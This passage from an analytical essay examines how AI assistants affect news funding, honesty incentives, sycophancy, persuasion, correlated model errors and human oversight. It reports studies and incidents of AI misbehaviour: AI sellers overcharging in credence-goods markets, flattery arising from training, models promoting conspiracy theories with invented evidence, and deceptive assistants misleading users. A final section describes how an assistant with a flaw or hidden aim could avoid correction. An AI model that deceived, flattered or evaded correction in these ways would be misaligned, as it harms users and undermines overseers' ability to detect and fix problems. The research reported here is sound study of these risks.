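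Payment per use would tie the money to what assistants draw on. If 800 of the 1,000 people who would have read the story now read a summary instead, the newspaper needs about 0.09 per summary to cover its loss of 70. It used to earn 0.15 per visit. In 2025 the internet company Cloudflare began testing a system that lets websites charge AI companies each time their software collects a page. Page collections are easier to measure than how much an article contributed to an answer, but a page collected once can serve millions of users. Paying by citation would reward national outlets that rewrite local stories, and neither method pays much for a fact-check that few people ask about. Payment per use has even less of a track record than licensing.

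Competition rules could give publishers more bargaining power against Google, since few can afford to leave its search results. The European Commission and Britain's Competition and Markets Authority have both begun to examine AI Overviews, and in January 2026 the British regulator proposed letting publishers keep their pages out of the summaries while staying in the search results. But a publisher that opts out alone may lose its citations to a competitor, so the right is worth more if many use it together. The closest evidence comes from Canada, where a 2023 law led Google to pay news publishers C$100 million a year. Meta responded by blocking news on Facebook and Instagram there, and AI companies could likewise stop using news from a country that made them pay.

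Subscriptions avoid part of the problem, because a subscriber's payment doesn't depend on how many articles they open. They also have some experimental support, since worry about fakes helped the *Süddeutsche Zeitung* keep existing subscribers. Attracting new ones may be harder, since people usually have to come across a newspaper before they will pay for it. The Forum on Information and Democracy (2026) warns that AI is weakening publishers' direct relationships with their audiences. Paywalls also leave assistants without a licence fewer good pages to use, so subscriptions may save the newspaper without improving the answers everyone else gets.

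Public funding deals with the paradox most directly, because a publicly funded broadcaster can give its reporting away. But whoever controls the money may control the news. Carragher and Carley found that press freedom tended to be higher in countries where independent public broadcasters had a larger share of news traffic, and lower where state-controlled media did. This doesn't show that public funding makes the press freer, since free countries may be better at keeping broadcasters independent. It also doesn't show how much reporting a given sum would buy.

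Assistants might also do more of the verification themselves. In the study by Wack and colleagues, models rejected 76% of the false stories that no certified fact-checker had covered, although they may have drawn on news reports. In NPR's test, ChatGPT noticed that the reported number of signatures on a Taiwanese petition seemed to come from Chinese state media rather than audited data. Such checking costs much less than sending a reporter. Full Fact's results suggest that assistants are weaker on new pictures and videos, but the charity reported 39 errors without saying how many questions it asked, so the error rate is unknown.

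Cheaper verification would help human reporters too. If AI tools cut the cost of the story in the example from 100 to 25, the newspaper would publish it even after losing 80% of its readers. The savings will be largest where the evidence is already in documents, data or images that software can read, and smaller where someone has to persuade a frightened witness to talk and to trust that their name will stay out of the story.

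## What assistants are paid and trained to say

An assistant may not faithfully pass on facts that reporters have established, and its user can seldom tell. AI companies therefore sell a credence good, as dentists and garages do. How honest an assistant's answers are depends partly on who rewards the company and for what. Users reward answers they like, while advertisers, owners and governments may each want something else.

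### AI sellers in a credence-goods market

Erlei (2025), in *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty*, replaced some or all of the people in Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter's experimental market with an AI model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Each market again had four sellers and four buyers, and buyers who stayed out still received a guaranteed 1.6. But each market lasted only one round, so no seller could gain from a good reputation.

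Erlei compared four types of market: AI on both sides, humans on both sides, AI sellers with human buyers, and human sellers who could delegate their decisions to the AI. In the last type, some sellers could also choose what the AI would aim for. The table gives the results for markets without liability or verifiability. Efficiency is the group's income as a share of the highest possible income. A market with no trade scores 27% because every buyer still gets the guaranteed payment.

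| Market | Buyers who chose a seller | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| AI sellers, AI buyers | 0% | 27% |
| Human sellers, human buyers | 66% | 61% |
| AI sellers, human buyers | 44–50% | 37–38% |
| Delegation, sellers choose the AI's objective, buyers see it | 80% | 74% |
| Delegation, sellers choose the AI's objective, buyers do not see it | 66% | 52% |
| Delegation to a profit-seeking AI, buyers see its objective | 56% | 52% |
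| Delegation to a profit-seeking AI, buyers do not see its objective | 70% | 51% |

Human buyers were right to trust AI sellers less than human ones. Erlei had instructed the AI sellers to maximise their own side's earnings, and they always gave the cheap treatment and charged for the expensive one. Human sellers had the same incentive, but only 15% to 20% of them overcharged. Compared with the all-human market, each group of buyers earned 4.5 to 8.9 less when the sellers were AI, and the sellers earned 1.2 to 6.0 more. A seller could therefore profit from using AI even though this made the market as a whole worse off. With liability, buyers trusted both kinds of seller equally. About 77% of them then chose a seller in each market, and efficiency was about 84% in both, though AI sellers usually kept more of the gains.

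Most human sellers delegated to an AI when they could. Given a choice of objective, many told the AI to maximise their own profit and many others told it to maximise the total earnings of both sides. When buyers couldn't see the objective, 53% went to a profit-seeking AI, which charged the lowest prices. When they could see it, only 11% did, and the share choosing an AI that maximised total earnings rose from 20% to 58%. Delegation therefore beat the all-human market only when sellers could choose the objective and buyers could see it.

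Sellers did best when every AI had a hidden profit objective. They earned 1.9 each, while buyers earned 1.2, less than the 1.6 they would have received for staying out. So a seller who doesn't have to disclose an AI's objective has a reason to hide it.

The disclosure in the experiment was also more reliable than a company's would be. Buyers saw the actual instruction the seller had chosen, and sellers had no reason to fake it because they did not know anyone might see it. An AI company can publish one objective and train for another, or try to train for the published one and fail.

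### What changes when trade repeats

People return to the same assistant repeatedly, which might make honesty profitable. *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (Erlei and Meub, 2026) tested this in simulated markets with GPT-5.1 agents as both buyers and sellers. In single-round markets without liability or verifiability, buyers traded only with sellers instructed to maximise everyone's earnings. Over 16 rounds, competition lowered prices until nearly all buyers took part, but profit-seeking sellers still gave them less service than they needed almost every time.

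The buyers mostly chose by price and seldom punished cheating. Letting them recognise sellers from earlier rounds raised the group's total income from $234 to $322 when sellers had no stated objective, but lowered it from about $15 to $9.75 a round when sellers sought profit. Sellers instructed to maximise everyone's earnings rarely cheated, whether or not buyers could recognise them, but they charged so little that they lost money.

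These games are a poor guide to how often real assistants mislead people. Companies do not simply instruct their assistants to maximise profit, and journalists and researchers test the products and publish the results. The one-round games probably exaggerate the temptation to cheat. Both sets of games probably exaggerate how much buyers learn, because the simulated buyers learned their earnings after every round, while an assistant's users often get no such feedback. Even with that feedback, the simulated buyers did little to discipline sellers.

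In both studies, the AI's goal strongly affected how it treated buyers. A real assistant's goals come mainly from its training.

### Why training on ratings can reward agreement

Sycophancy is an assistant's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. One likely source is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common stage of training:

1. The model writes two or more answers to the same question.
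2. A person picks the better one.
3. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict these choices and gives each answer a score.
4. The developer adjusts the assistant so that it produces high-scoring answers more often.

A rater who holds a mistaken belief may prefer an answer that agrees with it, and the reward model will then learn to score agreement highly. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) shows that training increases agreement with false claims when the reward model gives agreement a higher average score than correction.

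In a simplified version of the standard theory, let a be the share of raters who prefer an answer that agrees with a false claim to one that corrects it, and let k measure how strongly the developer trains on the scores. Training multiplies the odds that the assistant agrees with a false claim by (a/(1−a))^k. Suppose an assistant starts out agreeing with 40% of false claims, and 55% of raters prefer agreement. After training, it agrees with 45% of false claims if k = 1, 65% if k = 5 and 83% if k = 10. A slight preference among raters can therefore make the assistant much more likely to agree with false claims. If only 45% of raters prefer agreement, training with k = 10 instead cuts the share of false claims it agrees with from 40% to 8%.

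Human raters slightly prefer answers that agree with the user. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta, analysed three large sets of human choices. Leaving out ties, people chose the more agreeable answer about 59% of the time in two sets and 52% in the third. Much of this was harmless, because the user was often right. But the results depend on whom developers ask and how. When users made mistaken claims about morals or relationships, voters on Chatbot Arena, a public site for comparing models, favoured the more agreeable answer by 23 percentage points, while people in the third set slightly preferred the less agreeable one.

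OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 after this kind of training went wrong. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update made ChatGPT flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive actions. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which OpenAI thinks weakened the signal that had limited sycophancy. Some expert testers thought the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy, and the users who tried the update liked it. The company released it, then started to withdraw it three days after the rollout finished. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

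Ratings are probably not the only cause of sycophancy. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) measured sycophancy in three open models after each stage of training. A model usually learns to imitate example answers before it learns from preferences. By the end of that earlier stage, the models already had at least 92% of the sycophancy they would have after preference training. Preference training increased sycophancy in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points. Imitating examples had raised flattery about personal matters from 41–53% to 75–84%.

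All three models were small, and none learned from the live ratings of hundreds of millions of users, so the study does not contradict OpenAI's account of its update. User approval may also influence the examples, since developers take some from existing assistants. But a company that stopped using ratings would still have a sycophantic assistant unless it also changed the examples.

### What flattery does to users

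*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that 11 AI models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than human advisers did. The researchers also chose posts from the Reddit forum "Am I the Asshole?" in which readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong, so the human rate of siding with the writer was 0% by design. The models took the writer's side 51% of the time. But strangers on Reddit may be harsher than the friends people would otherwise ask.

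The same team had 800 people discuss a conflict from their own lives with either a flattering or a more critical AI. The flattering AI left people about one point surer, on a seven-point scale, that they were in the right, and half a point less willing to apologise or make amends. In another of the team's experiments, flattery had the same effect whether people believed the advice came from a human or an AI, so telling users they are talking to a machine may not protect them.

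People also trusted the flattering AI more and were more willing to use it again. They rated its answers 9% higher in quality, according to an earlier version of the paper (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025). A company that measures satisfaction could therefore mistake a worse adviser for a better one.

Longer use may add to the harm. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) assigned 1,400 American adults to use one of three kinds of AI or none. Those who used AI had 12 conversations with it over three weeks. The paper's title states the main result. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) uses a mathematical model to argue that a chatbot's repeated agreement can convince even a perfectly rational user of something false. It cites almost 300 documented cases of people who developed outlandish beliefs during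 long conversations with chatbots. Those cases don't show how common the problem is, because nobody knows how many similar conversations ended harmlessly.

Sycophancy also affects factual answers. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which ten models changed 46% of their answers on classification tasks when asked "are you sure?" Such figures vary with the wording of the test, so they are better for comparing models than for predicting how often users will see the problem.

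When Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 models a profile of the user just before the question, inappropriate agreement rose by about 7 percentage points. Assistants increasingly retain information about their users, so tests on blank accounts probably understate how much flattery regular users receive.

### Advertising and subscriptions

Advertising in assistants grew fast in 2026. OpenAI introduced it in ChatGPT in February. By the end of August, annualised advertising revenue had reached $1 billion, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries* reported that 20,000 advertisers had used the service by late August, and in October OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries* reported more than 100,000.

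EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026) reports that ChatGPT's ad revenue was running at $2 billion a year before the holiday season and $3 billion after Cyber Monday. Both figures extrapolate from a short period to a whole year, so the second may partly reflect Christmas shopping.

Subscriptions still bring in far more per person than advertising. Spread over 1.2 billion weekly users, $2 billion a year in advertising revenue is about $1.70 each, though many of those users see no ads. A $20-a-month subscription brings in $240 a year, about 140 times as much. OpenAI's total annualised revenue had already passed $20 billion by the end of 2025, so advertising probably still supplies less than a sixth of its income.

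When OpenAI announced the ads, it promised to label them and keep them from influencing ChatGPT's answers. *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (Osmundson, 2026) describes a language model that infers what the user wants from several turns of conversation, runs an auction among advertisers and places the winning ads. A labelled ad beside an answer resembles an ad beside a newspaper article. If an advertiser could pay to change the answer itself, this would be much closer to the issuer-pays model, and a user comparing two mattresses would have no easy way to tell that the answer had been paid for.

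Subscriptions give OpenAI a reason to keep its promise. In the model of Mathis, McAndrews and Rochet, a rating agency stays honest as long as a scandal would cost it enough income from ordinary business. Subscriptions are the comparable income for an AI company, and this incentive would weaken if advertising became most of the company's income. Some companies still don't run ads. Anthropic, for example, said in February 2026 that it would keep them out of Claude.

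Companies gain from assistants that flatter users, whether their income comes from subscriptions or ads. Subscribers who like a product renew, and free users who like it come back more often and see more ads. The source of income mainly affects who would benefit from a biased recommendation.

### Owners and governments

An owner can change an assistant's answers without waiting for customers to ask for it. The clearest examples come from Grok, an assistant made by Elon Musk's company xAI that also answers questions on his social network, X. Companies give their assistants standing instructions, called a system prompt, and new instructions take effect immediately, without any retraining. Grok's caused trouble three times in 2025:

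- In February, users found an instruction to ignore sources that said Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. An xAI executive blamed an employee who had acted without approval, and the company removed it.
- In May, Grok started bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. xAI blamed another unauthorised change and began publishing its system prompts.
- In July, xAI added an instruction not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims if they were well substantiated. Within days Grok was praising Hitler. The company removed the instruction, apologised, and blamed a code update that had made Grok echo extremist posts on X.

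The *New York Times* later asked Grok 41 political questions using successive versions of its published instructions. By mid-July, answers to more than half of them had moved to the right and about a third to the left. A few sentences of instructions can therefore steer an assistant, though not very precisely. That summer, testers also noticed Grok searching for Musk's posts before answering controversial questions, apparently without being instructed to.

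People noticed these changes because they were crude and, in the July case, because xAI had published the wording. If a company shifted its assistant's views gradually through training, outsiders would have no such text to find.

Governments influence what assistants say through law and purchasing. Chinese rules from 2023 require generated content to uphold "core socialist values", and under a 2024 technical standard, a model should refuse at least 95% of forbidden test questions. This helps explain why Chinese chatbots so often declined to debunk false pro-China claims in NewsGuard's tests.

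American pressure has been less direct. In July 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that meet standards of "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality". That month Missouri's attorney general demanded information from four AI companies after some chatbots ranked Trump last among recent presidents on antisemitism. Neither action dictated specific answers, but a company that wants to win government contracts or avoid an investigation may change its chatbot's answers without being ordered to.

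### How far the comparison with rating agencies holds

Paid checkers were most likely to fail when the party being checked chose and paid them, when errors took years to surface, when people had to use the result, and when all the checkers used the same model. Some of these conditions apply to assistants more than others.

For most factual questions, the person who relies on the answer chooses the assistant and often pays for it. This is an advantage over credit ratings, but it disappears when people ask about themselves. Someone who wants an opinion on their own essay, business plan or quarrel is like a bond issuer, who pays for a rating and hopes it will be favourable. They can also keep asking until they get the opinion they want. If an assistant endorses a bad business plan 30% of the time and each attempt is independent, someone who asks five times has an 83% chance of getting at least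 one endorsement.

Outsiders can also check an assistant's answers much sooner than they can check a mortgage rating. Suppose a secret deal raises the share of answers that recommend a sponsor's product from 50% to 52%. No single user would notice, but a tester could. To have an 80% chance of detecting the change, the tester would need about 10,000 answers from before the deal and 10,000 from after it, which software could collect in a few days at modest cost.

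Such tests work best on questions that anyone might ask. They miss most of what assistants tell people in private, where answers are increasingly personal and the user may discover a mistake late or never. An independent auditor could check a random sample of real conversations, much like the back-checks in Gujarat. That would require users' consent and strong privacy protections.

Almost nobody is legally required to use an assistant, but convenience is a weaker pressure to use one. Google puts AI summaries above its search results whether or not the user wants them, and many employees use whichever assistant their employer has bought.

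Many assistants run on the same few companies' models, so they are less independent than the number of brands suggests. The companies also train on similar text and compete for similar users. Cheng and colleagues found flattery in all 11 models they tested, so a user who switches assistants to avoid it may still be flattered.

### Competition, courts and published rules

Competition gives companies a reason to fix faults that users can see, but it works less well against flattery, because users like being flattered. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, many users complained that they had lost a warmer companion, and the company quickly restored the old model for paying customers. Buyers in Erlei's study rewarded better sellers, but only after they could see each AI's true objective. Regular published tests of sycophancy could give real users similar information, if they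 paid attention to the results.

Legal liability was the most effective safeguard in the laboratory, and courts have begun to apply it to chatbots. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay about C$800 after the airline's chatbot misinformed a customer about its fares. On 14 October 2026, eight US state attorneys general sued OpenAI, as Florida had in June. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Tech Policy Press, 2026) reports that they accuse the company of presenting ChatGPT as safe when it was not. Their complaints allege that ChatGPT encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI says it has built strong protections for young users and wants to work with the states on rules for the whole industry.

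The laboratory rule was far stricter than these laws because it forced every seller to solve the buyer's problem. In court, a plaintiff has to show that an answer caused harm and that the company is responsible. In 2025 a court in Georgia rejected a radio host's defamation claim over a false ChatGPT answer, partly because ChatGPT warned users about errors and the journalist who received the answer had not believed it. Chat logs preserve the exact advice, which makes a severe injury easier to trace to an assistant's advice than to a friend's. But if a slanted summary leaves a million voters slightly misinformed, none of them has much reason to sue. Liability can also make companies so cautious that their assistants decline questions they could have answered correctly.

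Users can read a company's published rules to learn what it says it wants from its assistant. OpenAI publishes its rules in the Model Spec, which it reorganised on 29 October 2026 around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Publishing such rules is close to disclosing an objective, as Erlei's sellers did, but the rules describe an intention and cannot guarantee how the assistant will behave. For example, the Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy when OpenAI released the flattering GPT-4o update.

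Rules still help outsiders recognise a failure, because a tester can compare the answers with what the company promised. This is easiest when the rules are specific. OpenAI's October revision dropped much of the detailed guidance on style and relies more on the model's judgement, because the company thinks more capable models need judgement in cases the instructions don't cover. That may produce better answers, but it leaves more room to argue over whether a particular answer broke the rules.

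## What is at stake if assistants decide what people come to believe

A slanted or mistaken answer does harm only if people believe it. In experiments, a few minutes of conversation with an AI model noticeably changed people's opinions, and many users did not realise when a model was misleading them. The extent of assistants' influence in everyday use is much less clear.

### How far a conversation moves political opinions

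*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) tested 19 AI models on 76,977 British adults. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement on a 0–100 scale, discussed the issue for about nine minutes with a model that the researchers had told which side to argue for, and then rated the statement again. Compared with people who had no such conversation, participants moved an average of 9.4 points towards the model's side. Those who initially disagreed moved 15.2 points.

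Around 40% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o on people's views remained a month later. A conversation also changed their views 41% to 52% more than a 200-word message written by the same model.

| Change to the model | Extra movement in opinion |
|---|---|
| A newer version of GPT-4o instead of an older one | 3.5 points |
| Picking each reply with software trained to predict persuasion (open models) | 2.3 points |
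| An instruction to use facts and evidence, instead of just "be as persuasive as you can" | 2.3 points |
| Ten times as much computing power in training | 1.6 points |
| Information about the person | 0.4 points |

The models persuaded people mainly by supplying many claims that sounded relevant. Each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points of extra movement in opinion. Information about the person made very little difference, although many people worry that AI will tailor its arguments to each voter.

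The two versions of GPT-4o were about the same size and differed in their later training, so a company could make its assistant considerably more persuasive in a routine update. Smaller developers could also build persuasive assistants, since a small open model was at least as persuasive as the older GPT-4o when the prediction software was used to pick its replies.

The most persuasive setups were also less accurate. When the researchers told the newer GPT-4o to use facts and evidence, its share of accurate claims fell from 78% to 62%. They estimate that a system built for maximum persuasion would move people 15.9 points. About 30% of its claims would be wrong, compared with 16% for the average setup.

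The false claims may not have helped the models persuade people. When the researchers told one model to make up information, it became no more persuasive. But that instruction raised its share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points, so this was a weak test. Perhaps models make false claims because they run out of good ones when they have to produce 20 or more in a short conversation.

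### Talking people out of conspiracy theories, and into them

The same ability can correct false beliefs. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, asked people who believed a conspiracy theory to explain why. GPT-4 Turbo then responded to their reasons with evidence. Their belief fell by about 20% on average, and the effect lasted at least two months.

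In 2026 *Science*, which published the study, warned readers about problems with the paper's data. Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* describes inconsistent screening of participants and stray rows added by a coding error. The main finding still looks sound. The researchers released corrected data on 2,044 people in September 2026, and the reduction was still about 20%. The political scientist Brendan Nyhan and his students also reproduced the result in two independent experiments, according to Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*.

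In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) ran two experiments with 2,193 people, removing one feature of the conversations at a time to find out why they worked. The full conversation reduced belief by 10.9 points on a 100-point scale in one experiment and 14.6 in the other, compared with 1.4 points for a chat about an unrelated topic. The effect did not clearly shrink when the researchers warned people that the AI would try to change their minds, presented the conversation as a debate or halved the length of the replies. A single message tailored to the person was about 79% as effective as the full conversation. But when the model had to persuade without facts or reasoning, belief fell by only 3.8 points.

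The first experiment could reliably detect only differences of six or seven points, so some of those features may matter a little. Most participants also remained believers. Only 17% to 23% of those who began on the "true" side of the scale ended on the "false" side.

People do not seem to change their minds just because a machine tells them to. Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, found that the conversations reduced these beliefs even when participants thought they were talking to a human. A separate team, Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026), in *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, concluded that chatbots succeed despite being recognised as AI. A well-informed person might be as persuasive, but few people know enough about every theory a stranger might bring up.

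Models can also argue for a conspiracy theory. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, recruited 3,996 Americans who were unsure about a theory and told a model to argue for or against it. The vast majority of the theories were false.

| Model | Belief when it argued for the theory | Belief when it argued against |
|---|---|---|
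| GPT-4o without safeguards | Up 13.6 points | Down 12.1 |
| Standard GPT-4o | Up 11.9 | Down 12.9 |
| Standard GPT-4o, told to use only accurate arguments | Up 4.6 | Down 11.0 |

True conclusions had no clear advantage on average unless the researchers told the model to be accurate. In the experiment without safeguards, people's trust in AI rose more after the model argued for the theory. These people had chosen theories they found partly believable, so a model that argued for one was also agreeing with them.

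The instruction to be accurate worked partly because the model sometimes argued against the theory once it had to stick to the facts. But accurate claims can mislead, as the real figures behind the "killer vaccine" story do. Standard GPT-4o still raised belief by 11.5 points in the quarter of its conversations with the most accurate claims. A fact-checker might find little to correct in those conversations.

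The researchers also tested newer models that kept their normal safeguards but were allowed to invent evidence. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 raised belief by 16 to 23 points. When told to promote the theory, GPT-5.2 mostly refused or argued against it, and belief fell by 14 points. A developer can therefore build a model that resists such instructions, but most leading developers had not done so when the tests took place.

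False beliefs were also reversible. After the first experiment's misleading conversations, a second AI conversation corrected the false claims, and belief fell to 5.8 points below where it had started. But this correction came immediately and went to everyone who had been misled, while many people outside a laboratory would never see a correction.

### When users skip the source

People may notice when a political argument is meant to persuade them, but a wrong answer to a factual question gives no such warning. Møller, Pierri and colleagues (2026), in *Overreliance on AI in Information-seeking from Video Content*, asked 917 people in the US and UK questions about short video clips. Some also had an AI assistant that had processed the clips. For some of these people, the assistant answered correctly for two rounds and then gave plausible wrong answers in the third.

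The table shows how many questions people answered correctly about one- to five-minute clips, calculated from the differences Møller and colleagues report.

| Help available | Watched the relevant part | Did not watch it |
|---|---|---|
| Video only | 86% | 50% |
| Video and helpful assistant | 93% | 85% |
| Video and deceiving assistant | 81% | 17% |

An honest assistant was very useful to people who skipped the video. But when the assistant deceived them, their accuracy was about 32 points lower than with no assistant and 68 points lower than with an honest one. Among people who watched the relevant part, a deceptive assistant lowered accuracy by only about five points compared with no assistant. Average confidence stayed at about 4.5 out of 5 whether people had no assistant, an honest one or a deceptive one.

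People chose whether to watch the video, so the more careful ones may have been more likely to watch it. They were also paid by the hour for a task with no consequences, which gave them little reason to check. A few did become suspicious, and the share who asked the assistant and then checked the video rose from about 10% with the honest assistant to 14% with the deceiving one. For shorter clips, the share rose from 8% to 16%.

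Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025), in *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, use the word "epistemia" for the feeling of knowing something without having done the work of judging it. The stable confidence ratings fit that description. They also argue that language models have no internal way to tell true statements from false ones. That is harder to reconcile with the conspiracy experiments, in which telling GPT-4o to be accurate reduced the share of false claims in its arguments for conspiracy theories from 23% to 6%. The model could hardly have done that without some way to tell which claims were false.

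### From experiments to daily use

These experiments probably overstate the effect of one ordinary conversation. Researchers paid people to take part and told the models to persuade or deceive them. Participants usually heard only one side. Hackenburg and colleagues doubt that many people would choose to have a long, fact-heavy political discussion. Few Americans had used chatbots for information about the 2026 elections.

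But people use assistants repeatedly, and often stop checking the answers after getting many correct ones. A slant can also reach everyone who uses the product. If an assistant with 20 million users in a country changed the vote of one in 200 of them, it would change 100,000 votes. A survey experiment would need a very large sample to detect an effect that small.

Warnings that give people a reason for suspicion may make an assistant somewhat less persuasive. In DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, ChatGPT talked to 2,144 Americans about a mistaken belief they held on economic policy. Telling people that the model was biased against their party reduced its persuasive effect by 28%. Because the model was right, the warning left people worse informed than they would have been without it. A politician could do the same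 by accusing an accurate assistant of bias.

Repeated use could also change how people form beliefs. Guingrich, Mehta and Bhatt (2026), in *Belief Offloading in Human-AI Interaction*, distinguish storing a phone number outside one's head from letting an outside source form or maintain one's beliefs. They call this belief offloading, and give three conditions for it:

- **Uptake:** a person adopts a belief at least partly because of what the AI said.
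- **Commitment:** the person reasons from that belief or acts on it.
- **Integration:** the belief lasts and keeps guiding the person in other situations.

Guingrich and colleagues give the example of a newcomer to Cambridge who asks an AI where to buy groceries. It suggests Waitrose, an expensive supermarket. The newcomer keeps shopping there and gradually starts to identify with a "posh" group, although their own values might have led them to the cheaper Aldi. The researchers think such effects can spread, because changing one central belief affects the beliefs connected to it.

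A friend's recommendation can also shape what someone believes, and Hardwig argued that people get most of their beliefs from others anyway. Guingrich and colleagues reply that an AI generates or combines ideas instead of just passing on what someone else believes, though good teachers do that too. Scale is a stronger difference. A few companies' models advise people who would otherwise have asked different friends, so one update could shift many people's beliefs in the same direction. Guingrich and colleagues' paper is theoretical and doesn't measure how often any of this happens.

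### What a second assistant adds

Someone who doubts one assistant can ask another, but this helps less if the two make the same mistakes. In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet showed that if voters are independent and each is right more than half the time, the majority becomes almost certain to be right as the group grows. With five independent advisers who are each right 80% of the time, the majority is right 94% of the time.

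Now suppose that on 60% of yes-or-no questions all five advisers repeat the same source, which is right 80% of the time. On the rest, they answer independently. Each adviser is still right 80% of the time, but their errors now have a correlation of 0.6.

| | Independent advisers | Correlation of 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Majority is right | 94% | 86% |
| All five agree | 33% | 73% |
| A unanimous answer is right | 99.9% | 84% |

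Agreement becomes more common and much less informative. A person who hears five advisers agree should be only slightly more confident than after hearing one.

A standard formula, which *Model Capability Dominates* (2026) applies to AI answers in mathematics competitions, expresses this as an effective number of advisers. If n advisers have errors with an average correlation of ρ (rho), they are worth

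n/(1+(n−1)ρ)

independent ones. It comes from averaging estimates, because the average of n correlated estimates is as precise as the average of this many independent ones. For five advisers and a correlation of 0.6, the result is 5/3.4, or about 1.5. Adding more barely helps, because the effective number can never exceed 1/ρ, which here is 1.67. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) found almost exactly this correlation, 0.59, between small models making rough numerical estimates. Thirty answers from different models were worth about 1.65 independent ones.

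Larger models also share many of their errors:

- In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026), the errors of 15 leading models had average correlations of 0.46 on one set of questions and 0.38 on a harder one.
- *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) asked models to judge which of two answers was better. Errors had a correlation of 0.42 between leading models from different companies and 0.40 between different Gemini models, so switching companies hardly helped.
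- *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between forecasting errors by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini. Some of this is unavoidable, because a surprising event makes every sensible forecaster wrong at once. The paper gives 0.1 to 0.3 as typical for human forecasters, but those figures come from other research.

Better models may be more alike in the mistakes they make. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. More accurate models agreed on more of their errors, even when they came from different companies. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that failed a question chose the same wrong answer 87% of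 the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, less often than the best single model, at 90.5%.

Some models, however, are only weakly correlated. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* found a correlation of 0.07 between leading models and open ones that anyone can download. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.12 between Claude and Gemini on 62 tasks, while most of the other models had correlations of about 0.9 with one another. Some pairs of assistants may therefore be fairly independent on some subjects, but users have no easy way to know which pairs.

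Two assistants whose errors have a correlation of 0.42 are worth about 1.4 independent ones. Suppose both are right 80% of the time on yes-or-no questions and share errors as the five advisers do. If they agree, the user should be 87% confident, compared with 94% if they were independent. The second assistant would contradict about 46% of the first one's errors, compared with 80% if it were independent. Asking a second assistant is therefore well worth a minute of the user's time on an important question. But when the two disagree, each is equally likely to be right, and the user needs another source.

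The average correlation between models can also hide rare cases in which they all fail together. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* found that all 15 leading models got the same 3% or so of questions wrong. A standard statistical model based on their average correlation had predicted 0.1% for one set of questions and 0.5% for the other. Financial analysts used the same kind of model for collateralized debt obligations, where it had the same weakness. Only 22 questions were involved, though, and the answer key may be wrong for some of them.

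### How a flawed assistant could escape correction

In AI safety, alignment means getting an AI system to pursue the aims that people intend. Developers are unlikely to achieve this perfectly at the first attempt, so people have to be able to notice problems and fix them. Reliance on assistants could weaken that ability:

1. People correct an AI system when they believe something is wrong with it.
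2. They increasingly form their beliefs, including beliefs about AI, with the help of AI systems.
3. A system with a flaw or a hidden aim may give them a picture of the world in which the problem does not show.
4. They therefore leave the system as it is, and the problem lasts.

An assistant can mislead people without having a hidden aim. If it has learned a false theory about a medicine, it will repeat that theory when a user asks whether its earlier advice was sound. An assistant with a hidden aim would be more dangerous because it could adapt its answers to avoid discovery.

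People do not always need an assistant to tell them that something is wrong. A user whom an assistant sends to a closed museum discovers the mistake on arrival, and an engineer can test an assistant on questions with known answers. The argument that people depend on assistants to learn of problems is strongest for problems that nobody experiences personally, such as a slant in summaries of foreign news. Even if a test reveals the slant, someone has to believe the results before anything changes.

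The general public still depends little on AI for beliefs about AI, since very few people call AI their main source of news. Researchers depend on it more, because they often use one model to grade another. Kim and colleagues found that a model used as a judge overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from the same company, because it made some of the same mistakes and so marked them as correct. The studies of persuasion and video also used AI models to check claims or grade answers, but the researchers compared a sample with human judgements and found close agreement.

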